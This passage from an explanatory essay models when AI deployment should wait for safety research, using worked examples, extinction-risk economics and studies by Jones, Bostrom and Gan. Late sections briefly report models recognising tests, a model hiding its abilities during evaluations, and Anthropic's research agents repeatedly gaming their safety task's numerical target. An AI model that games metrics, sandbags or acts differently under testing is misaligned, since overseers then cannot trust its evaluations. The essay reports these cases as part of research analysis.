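OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It expects that some future models may pose unacceptable risks despite their benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release something the model has produced instead of the model itself. It also calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI went further and called for international agreement on when AI development should slow down or stop.

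Supporters of gradual release can reply that large failures often have smaller precursors. A company might notice people trying to misuse a weak model before a stronger one could give them real help, and improve its safeguards in time. This is a good reason to monitor the weaker model closely, but it doesn't justify releasing the stronger one before the safeguards are ready. Monitoring also offers little protection against a danger that appears without smaller precursors.

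Learning step by step also takes time between steps. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit linked to the company, says the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies is speed, and notes that people took millennia to learn to live safely with fire. It took only a few days to expose a flattering chatbot, but other effects could take longer to appear. If an AI tutor's effect on writing takes two years to appear and the school replaces the tutor every six months, teachers will be using the fourth replacement by the time they can judge the original. They will have learned something about AI tutors in general, but they may not know whether the one their pupils are using is safe.

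## How severe the possible harm must be

In the running example, a harmful technology does damage of 40 per period. If nobody can withdraw it, deploying it now is worth 1.9 × (10 − 0.2d), where d is the damage per period and 1.9 is the present value of receiving 1 in each of the two periods. This is negative when d exceeds b/µ = 10/0.2 = 50, and the planner should then hold the technology back even if nobody is doing any research.

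Below the threshold, the decision may depend on research. If research is certain to reveal any harm by the second period, waiting for it is worth 7.2, however large the damage d. Deploying now is worth more only if d is below about 31.

| Damage per period | No research under way | Research certain to reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 31 to 50 | Deploy | Wait for the findings |
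| Above 50 | Hold back | Wait for the findings |

The prospect of research changes what the planner does today only in the middle range. In that range, a call for more research is also a call for more caution. Less reliable research narrows the range by raising its lower limit towards 50.

When the damage is above 50, research is useful only if it could lead to later deployment, and the more severe the possible harm, the more reliably the research must detect it. A study that finds no harm can justify deployment only if its detection probability λ is at least (µd − b) / (µ(d − b)). The study must therefore catch at least 20 per cent of harmful technologies if the damage is 60, and 96 per cent if it is 1,000.

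The threshold is also 50 for a technology that the planner can withdraw, provided that laboratory research will reveal the harm anyway, because deploying it in the meantime brings an expected loss. If only use can reveal the harm, and full use is certain to do so, the threshold rises to 86.

### Rare disasters and likely nuisances

A small chance of a severe harm and a large chance of a moderate one can have the same expected damage. All four technologies below have an expected damage of 8 per period, so deploying any of them irreversibly for two periods is worth 3.8.

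| Probability of harm | Damage per period | Value of perfect information in one period | Value of waiting for certain research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 0.002 | 4,000 | 7.98 | 8.98 |

One technology might be an office assistant that will probably waste as much time as it saves. Even if it does, its users lose nothing overall, so a planner has no reason to delay it for a study. Another might be a model with a one-in-500 chance of contributing to a disaster. A planner who delays that model until there is reliable research gives up little and may avoid an enormous loss.

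Rare harms are also harder to assess. For the last technology, the planner should deploy without research if the probability of harm is 0.002 but not if it is 0.003. Few people could defend such a fine distinction. Experience helps little, because even a dangerous technology of this kind might run for years without an accident.

### Putting a figure on extinction

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Including this outcome in the calculation requires a value for d. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value that people place on their own lives. US estimates imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

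In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year of use, but each year also carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

This is the rule that µd must not exceed b, with both measured in years of consumption. At first the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain of 10 per cent, so society should use the AI. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, and society should not use it at all.

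As people become richer, they have more to lose and gain less from each further increase in consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent, society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is

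6 + ln c  if relative risk aversion is 1
7c − 1  if it is 2

In the first case, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the value reaches ten, which takes 40 years of AI use and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. In the second, consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent risk. Most people would probably find the first answer reckless. Jones notes that many economists assume a risk aversion above 1, which puts a ceiling on well-being however much people consume.

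### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, with some immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
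|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because well-being is already fairly close to its ceiling. Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years that extinction would take.

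These limits are close to some estimates of the actual risk. Jones's later work cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. At a risk aversion of 2, either level of risk would be too high to accept for AI that brought only growth, but not for AI that also halved the death rate.

### The cost of a delay

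The high limits for AI that lengthens lives come from comparing deploying AI now with never deploying it. Slowing deployment only postpones it, and Jones says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be reduced. His second model can be extended to quantify this.

Suppose relative risk aversion is 2, the risk of extinction is 4 per cent, and extinction is the only harm counted. If the only alternative were never to use AI, society should take the risk for the sake of growth alone. But if society can wait a year to do research, and will give up AI for good if the research exposes the danger, waiting is better as long as the research has at least a 3 per cent chance of exposing it. If AI would also halve the death rate, a year's delay would lead to many more deaths, and the research would need about a 20 per cent chance.

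When AI also halves the death rate, most of the harm from the delay comes from lost medical progress. Showing that a delay would do too much harm therefore requires evidence that AI will soon save many lives, and that safer, more specialised systems could not provide the same treatments.

Gan estimates what customers would lose in a scenario of rapid AI development. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original schedule for developing new models a year late. It serves no customers until it finishes, 30 months after the start. Over five years, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the service. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, even if safety research is about a third less productive than Gan's main assumption. The 75 per cent is much higher than most estimates, but the scenario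 shows how a long interruption can take away a fairly small share of the benefits over several years.

### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Giving these people more weight increases d and lowers the risk that any given benefit can justify. If they all count fully and the future has no end, Jones finds that even infinite consumption would not justify any risk of extinction.

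When the choice is between deploying AI now and never deploying it, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. In one of Jones's calculations, which assumes infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer.

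This figure assumes that people who turn down AI today can never have the longer lives it would bring. If society can adopt AI a year later, future generations still get nearly all of the benefit. As long as the delay doesn't change how many people are born later, it mainly harms people alive now, while extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Concern for future people is then a reason to accept a delay that makes AI safer.

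Governments can take the risk seriously without settling the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They object to one prominent argument from the value of the distant future because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government could not adopt as policy.

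### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large.

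US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual income of $85,000. How much of this a society should actually spend depends on whether the spending works. Jones's main calculation uses these assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1 per cent over the next ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
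- Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the part that can be eliminated.
- Future generations do not count.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of income if the initial risk is instead 0.5 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if the calculation also counts one future generation as large as the present one.

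Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small, such as 0.1 per cent, or when spending would barely reduce it. The average depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and Jones assumes a range for this effect rather than measuring it.

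A slowdown also costs income, so the same values apply to it. A year's delay that cost 5 per cent of average income, or about $4,250 per person, would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by more than about 0.04 percentage points. We can then compare research funding and delay by how much risk each removes per dollar.

### Extremes that nobody can estimate well

These calculations use a single probability of extinction. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers what happens when nobody knows the probabilities of the worst outcomes well. We can learn much less from observation about extreme outcomes than about ordinary ones, because extreme outcomes are so rare. An analyst therefore has to use a fat-tailed distribution, which gives extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution does.

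*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) illustrates the difference with records. A new record in the 100-metre sprint is usually close to the old one. Hurricane damage is less predictable. Hurricane Katrina did 10 per cent more damage than the next most destructive US hurricane since 1980, which did 44 per cent more than the third. When a harm is fat-tailed, the worst case so far is a poor guide to how bad the next could be.

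Fat tails can make the expected damage depend almost entirely on the extremes. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-10 chance of causing damage of 10, a 1-in-100 chance of causing 100, a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected damage. If the benefit of deployment is 10, an analyst who counts only the first three possibilities gets a total of 3 and recommends deployment, while one who counts more than ten recommends against it. If each probability were instead a hundredth of the one before, the total would never exceed about 1.1, and where the analyst stopped would hardly matter.

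Weitzman applies this to global warming. Drawing on 22 studies and allowing for gases that warming itself would release, he estimates about a 5 per cent chance that temperatures will eventually rise by more than 10°C, and about a 1 per cent chance that they will rise by more than 20°C. He calls these figures "wildly uncertain", but his argument depends only on nobody being able to rule such outcomes out. Under his assumptions and the usual measures of well-being, people would give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little consumption in a ruined future. To get a finite answer, he has to set a value on the survival of civilisation. That value affects the result more than the discount rate, which economists had mostly been arguing about.

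One objection is that the losses are not unlimited. The economist William Nordhaus points out that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as fat tails. Conte and Kelly agree that the world is finite, but note that a distribution with a very high upper limit behaves much like one with no limit. Although the expected loss is then finite, it may still depend mostly on where the analyst puts the limit.

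A second objection is that the tails may not be fat. Conte and Kelly know of no study that has tested whether the probabilities of extreme warming fall slowly enough to make the tail fat, and there is almost no evidence about how warming of 7°C or more would affect economies. They find nothing that contradicts Weitzman, but a lack of data is weak support for the claim that the tails are fat.

The argument can also count against delay, which carries risks of its own. Sunstein raised this objection to the strongest precautionary principle. If delay might leave the world without a defence against a deadly pandemic, both delaying and deploying have fat-tailed risks. Weitzman's reasoning then shows that a calculation that leaves out the extremes is unreliable, but not which policy is safer.

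For AI, the first objection has some force if only people now alive count, since they can lose no more than their lives in an extinction. The uncertainty is then mainly about the probability of extinction, and a milder version of Weitzman's argument still applies. Suppose two equally credible experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, almost entirely because of the second expert. Unless the planner has a reason to dismiss the higher estimate, the decision will depend on it. Someone who thinks even this average is meaningless may prefer a rule based on the worst case.

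### The argument that speed is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing down may not reduce the danger. They start from the premise that existing technologies such as nuclear weapons already put the world at risk. If each year at the present stage carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk is about 9.5 per cent over a century but only 4.9 per cent over half a century. Faster progress towards a safer stage therefore lowers the total risk, even if some stages on the way are more dangerous. A world that stopped at any stage with some yearly risk would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

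Their second premise is that richer societies will pay more for safety. When people consume a lot, giving up a little matters less to them, and they have more to protect. Risk then rises with technology at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution have done. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if relative risk aversion is above 1, the condition that also made Jones's society cautious. In one simulation, the chance of survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

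The argument is weaker if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them. If each introduction carries a fixed risk, going faster brings the risks forward without changing their total. If introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, going faster raises the total. The revised paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), confirms this exception in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), but still concludes that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

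Someone can accept all this and still want to slow the deployment of a particular AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse faster progress across all technologies together, and they say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky ones. In their model, society becomes safer partly by giving up some consumption to reduce risk, for instance by banning dangerous methods of production. Holding back a hazardous AI system while medicine and other research continue would be another example.

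Their result also depends on safety keeping pace with other technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a rate that depends only on time, so speeding up other technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI safety research may partly fit this example if some experiments take a year however urgent the results are. A rich society's willingness to pay for safety does not help if it comes too late. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that people may fail to take precautions if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger.

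Gan's scenario includes both kinds of danger, half from operating the current model and half from moving to a stronger one. During a 12-month pause at the start, the model already in use adds a risk of about 1.8 per cent. But the safety research done during the pause cuts all later risk by nearly two-thirds, and the total probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan chose the productivity of the research to match the AI Futures Project's figure of 40 per cent, so the benefit is an assumption. The pause adds little risk because the first model is low-risk. Near the end of development at full speed, the model in use is so dangerous that pausing with it still running would carry a risk of about 45 per cent in the first month.

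## How fast research must be

If nobody can withdraw the technology in the running example, waiting a year is better than deploying now, provided the research is certain to expose any harm. Research is rarely that certain, so the case for waiting depends on the lowest detection probability λ at which waiting is still better than deploying.

### The slowest research worth waiting for

Suppose research makes the same progress whether or not anyone is using the technology. Irreversible deployment now is worth (1 + δ)(b − µd), the expected gain over both periods. A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period, and in the second deploys unless the research has exposed harm. There is a probability λµ that the technology is harmful and the research exposes it, which saves the planner a loss of d − b. Waiting is therefore worth δ[(b − µd) + λµ(d − b)], and it is the better choice if λ is above

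λ* = (b − µd) / (δµ(d − b))

The numerator is the gain the planner gives up by waiting, and the denominator is the loss that perfect research would prevent, discounted by one period. With damage of 40, λ* is 2/5.4, or about 0.37, so the research must catch at least 37 per cent of harmful technologies within the year.

If research is equally likely to expose an undiscovered harm at any moment, research that catches 37 per cent of harms within a year takes 2.2 years on average to find a given harm.

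| Damage per period | Lowest detection probability that justifies waiting | Longest average time to find a harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No research is good enough | No research is fast enough |
| 35 | 0.67 | 11 months |
| 40 | 0.37 | 2.2 years |
| 45 | 0.16 | 5.8 years |
| 50 | 0 | No limit |

The worse the possible harm, the slower research can be and still justify waiting. At a harm of 50, which is b/µ, the planner loses nothing by waiting, so any chance of finding the harm is enough. If only use can reveal the harm, λ is zero while the planner waits, so waiting achieves nothing.

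Now suppose the damage is 40 and a government funds research while letting an irreversible deployment go ahead. The findings cannot change that decision. The government would do better to delay the deployment until the results arrive if λ is above 0.37, and to allow it without funding the research if λ is below 0.37. Funding the research and deploying anyway can be the best policy only if the research will inform a later decision or produce a safeguard. In this range, anyone who wants research to inform the deployment decision is therefore also asking for a delay.

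The threshold also makes small research programmes poor value. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 gains nothing, because the planner deploys either way, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.54. Suppose a budget could buy a detection probability of 0.3 for each of two such technologies, or 0.6 for one of them. Spending it all on one would gain 1.24, while splitting it would gain nothing.

These thresholds are probably too strict for a technology that will be used for a long time, because with only two periods, a one-period delay uses up half of the technology's life. λ* falls from 0.37 to 0.11 if the technology would stay in use for five periods, and to 0.04 if it would stay in use forever. Copies of a published model may circulate for many years, so even rather unreliable research could justify delaying the model's release by a year.

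### The best length of delay

A planner who can choose any length of delay also has to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose that launching a system now carries a risk R of catastrophe, and that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate k, so that after t years it is R·e^(−kt). Each year of delay costs c, and a catastrophe costs L. The planner wants to minimise ct + R·e^(−kt)·L, and the best delay is

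t* = ln(kRL/c) / k, or zero if this is negative

At the start, research reduces the expected loss by kRL a year. If that is less than c, waiting is never worthwhile. Otherwise the planner should wait until the yearly reduction has shrunk to c.

In the table, RL/c is 10, meaning that the expected loss from launching now is as large as the cost of ten years' delay.

| Rate of research, k | Risk removed in a year | Best delay | Share of the original risk left at launch |
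|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0 years | 100% |
| 0.27 | 24% | 3.7 years | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 2.3 years | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.8 years | 2% |

The best delay is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Very slow research achieves too little during a delay to justify waiting, and very fast research is soon finished. Extra funding can therefore lengthen or shorten the best delay. If a funder raises k from 0.1 to 0.27, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting almost four years. Raising k further shortens the delay and also makes the launch safer.

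The turning point comes when k equals 2.72c/(RL), so it depends on the stakes. If RL/c were 100 instead of 10, the longest delay would be 37 years, reached when research removes less than 3 per cent of the risk each year. Few people would trust a forecast of steady progress over 37 years.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies similar reasoning to very advanced AI. In that model, the drawback of delay is the chance that some other catastrophe happens first. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

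### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes into account the deaths that delay would allow. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could develop treatments for ageing and disease. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

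Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the risk must be below 33 per cent.

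He then allows for delay. Safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. These are the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Share of risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
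| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The pattern is the same as in the simpler formula. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best delay rises from zero to 9.4 years and then falls to one year.

The average person in this model has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year, so another year's delay is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points or more. Under this rule, the launch comes when the remaining risk is about 19 per cent if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, or about 3 per cent if it removes half. Faster research makes the launch much safer even where it hardly changes the date.

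Bostrom also varies what people are assumed to value. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best delays are as follows.

| Assumption | 1% of risk removed per year | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
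| Also, extra years add less to an already long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

People with quite different values can agree on a delay of three or four years when research is fast. When it is slow, the best delay could be zero or several decades, depending on value judgements that no safety research will settle.

### A brief pause late in development

Bostrom expects research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly.

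In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until the system exists. The rate then jumps to 70 per cent a year for almost four months, drops to 25 per cent for another year, returns to 5 per cent and eventually falls to 2 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as the fast progress does. If developers could skip the first five years, a planner facing the 20 per cent risk would want them to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

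The recommendation depends on these rates, which are only illustrations. Gan tested the idea in the scenario based on the AI Futures Project's figures, in which development takes 18 months at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. No later start does better, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. If productivity stays constant but half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, starting two months later makes almost no difference. Waiting clearly helps only if productivity triples and half of the early learning stops being useful. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

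Gan and Bostrom disagree partly about what happens during the pause. In Gan's model, the latest system keeps running and may cause a catastrophe, so after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. Bostrom imagines researchers studying a system that nobody has yet deployed at scale. His late pause is therefore more attractive if developers can contain the system securely while they study it.

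Bostrom also works out what a planner should do if researchers can test the system during the pause. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years after the system is ready, although the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, testing postpones the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. The planner is better off in both because it can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. Bostrom adds that this requires decision-makers who are willing and able to act on the results.

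He does not conclude that governments should impose a pause. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress could be dangerously sudden afterward. A pause might also never end.

### Objections to the calculation

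In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations. He adds that Bostrom leaves out much of what people alive today want, since many of them care about what happens after they die. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

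Bostrom debated similar objections on the forum LessWrong, where he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting healthy years leaves out these wishes. Habryka thought that counting only existing people largely determined the answer. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked the whole human future on a slim chance of immortality.

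Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are only one part of a more complete view of the decision, but are worth analysing separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the delays in his tables are not recommendations.

One reader showed how much the delays depend on this choice. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and research that removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the best delay for existing people is eight months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The risk would then be about 6 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent after eight months.

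Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. But he does show that if death rates fell sharply once the system was ready, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

These objections change what counts as slow research, but not the finding that delays should be longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. The more weight people give to the future, the slower the research they should be willing to wait for.

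### When money can buy speed

Faster research can be worth a great deal. In the running example, suppose research certain to reveal any harm takes six months instead of a year. If the technology is harmless, the planner can then use it for an extra half-year, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 = 4. That is twice the expected gain from a year of deployment without research. The planner should be willing to pay up to 4 for the extra speed, but more money doesn't always make research faster.

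Some experiments have to follow one another. Imagine a 12-month project with eight months of tests that teams could divide among themselves, and four months of experiments that each depend on the result of the last. Doubling the number of teams would shorten the project to eight months, but even an unlimited budget could not shorten it to less than four.

Other studies are slow because the harm takes time to appear. If an AI tutor gradually weakens pupils' writing over two years, the effect after one year may be half as large. Researchers can detect this smaller effect with the same confidence, but they need about four times as many pupils, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the harm appears only when the pupils move to a school without the tutor, a larger sample won't reveal it any sooner.

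A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. When few researchers can do a particular kind of work, a sudden grant may mostly raise their salaries or draw them away from other safety projects. Training new researchers can take years. A funder who expects a difficult release decision in three years may therefore get more from steady funding that starts now than from a larger sum just before the decision.

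Computing power is easier to buy, but each addition may achieve less than the one before. Gan assumes that half of a developer's normal progress on safety needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers also learn by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Under these assumptions, a developer that raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 per cent to 45 per cent would learn twice as fast, and one that raised it to 100 per cent would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

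In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and delay development by no more than a year, but does not know how productive safety research is. If research might be less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's main estimate, no policy can guarantee both. Doing safety research first and then resuming development can guarantee both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the estimate. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work between those figures.

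If research is slower than the regulator hoped, the regulator has to accept either more risk or a longer delay, and promising to fund research does not determine which.

### Findings that go out of date

Research also has to keep up with the systems it studies. A finding about one model may not hold for its successor, and the decision to deploy a model should depend on how much people understand about that model.

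Suppose that each year researchers come to understand a fraction of what they do not yet know, at rate r, while new models make existing findings obsolete at rate g. If u is the share of the current system's important behaviour that they understand, then

change in u per year = r(1 − u) − gu

The share settles where the gains and losses balance:

u = r / (r + g)

With r = 0.5 and g = 1.5, the share of the behaviour that researchers understand levels off at 25 per cent. Doubling the rate of research raises this to 40 per cent. Halving the rate of obsolescence, for instance by releasing substantially new models half as often, has the same effect. Doing both raises it to 57 per cent.

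Funding research and slowing deployment are substitutes here, so the better choice depends on what each costs. If research is cheap to speed up, a government doesn't need to slow releases. If doubling the speed of research takes nine times the computing power, as it would from Gan's starting point, releasing new models less often may be the cheaper way to understand them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the usual interval between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. The model treats all new systems as equally disruptive, although many updates change little. If the changes come faster than the responses, safety work may fall behind. But existing restrictions might already cover the new behaviour, and the developer can hold back deployment until further controls are ready.

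An experiment at Anthropic suggests that some findings do not transfer well even between models that exist at the same time. According to TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. The task stands in for the future problem of humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the full potential gain), human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the AI agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents had worked on small models, and the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models.

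### Recent progress

Evidence about the speed of safety research is mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, but by 2026 its researchers could predict many changes in a model's behaviour by replaying old conversations. Over the same period, however, models became better at recognising tests, which makes other evaluations less reliable.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is further from its goal. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still often cannot trace how a model reaches a particular output, and Pachocki does not expect a satisfactory theory of trained behaviour soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones, but Gan notes that this gives regulators no figure to rely on.

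This evidence is too general for a planner who needs to know whether λ is above 0.37. λ might be well above 0.37 for frequent misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single response, and close to zero for a model that hides its abilities during tests. The planner has to estimate λ for the particular harm and deadline.

### Whether AI can speed up the research

AI could remove some of these limits by doing the work of scarce researchers. In 2022, the longest tasks that models could complete about half the time were ones that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, according to estimates by the research organisation METR cited in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). That length rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is trying to automate AI research.

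Long tasks are not necessarily open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

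The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers. The agents had started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more money would not have helped.

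The study is small, with only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tasks with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but stronger models have come out since.

Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 performed far better than the other models by choosing experiments well and carrying them out carefully.

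AI that helps only with engineering can speed up a project by a limited amount, because people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. If engineering takes 60 per cent of the time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes two and a half times as fast. In the running example with damage of 40, that speedup would still be enough to justify waiting for safety research that would otherwise take five years on average to find a harm.

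But AI also speeds up the development of new models. If it doubles both the rate of research r and the rate of obsolescence g, the share of behaviour that researchers understand does not change. Automation could even reduce that share, because a computer can measure training speed more easily than safety. Anthropic's agents repeatedly tried to game the numerical target for their safety task.

Automated research may not yet be fast enough to have either effect on a large scale. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google judged its Gemini 4 Argon model to be below Google's thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. FutureSearch gives about a 30 per cent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027. A planner who expects research to become much faster after that has a reason to wait for the speedup, provided that the pace of new releases does not also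 rise.

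## When no probabilities can be given

The calculations so far need a probability of harm, and many people who admit that AI is poorly understood decline to give one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there is no past record to check them against.

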